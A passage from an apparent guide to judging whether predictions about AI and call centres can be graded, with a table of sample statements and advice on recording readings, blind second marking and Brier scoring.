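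| "If regulators approve our system, waiting times will fall by half." | Gradeable once the reader states a reading | The reader must specify the approval, whose waiting times count and by when, and annul the forecast if approval never comes |
| "Governments should start retraining these workers now." | Not a forecast | It is advice, though it suggests that the speaker expects job losses |
| "One day, nobody will have to wait on hold." | A forecast, but not gradeable | It has no deadline, so nothing can prove it wrong |

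The reader should write down the readings before the outcomes are known, and preferably have a second person mark the text without seeing the first set of marks. If the two disagree about a sentence, it probably has more than one reasonable reading, and the record should keep both readings and grade each separately. For example, if 90 percent of US call centres use some AI in March 2032 but only 20 percent settle most calls without a person, the third sentence is true on one reading and false on the other.

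Before the deadline, a reader who can contact the speaker should ask which interpretation is right. Otherwise, the reader should note in the record that the interpretation is their own. They should also label any probability they add to calculate a Brier score as their own.

Finally, the record should include the sentences that nobody could grade. If this speaker opens the Tokyo office on time, a record without them would show "100 percent correct", based on the only sentence that was gradeable as written. That score would be accurate, but it wouldn't measure whether the speaker understood what AI would do to call centres.
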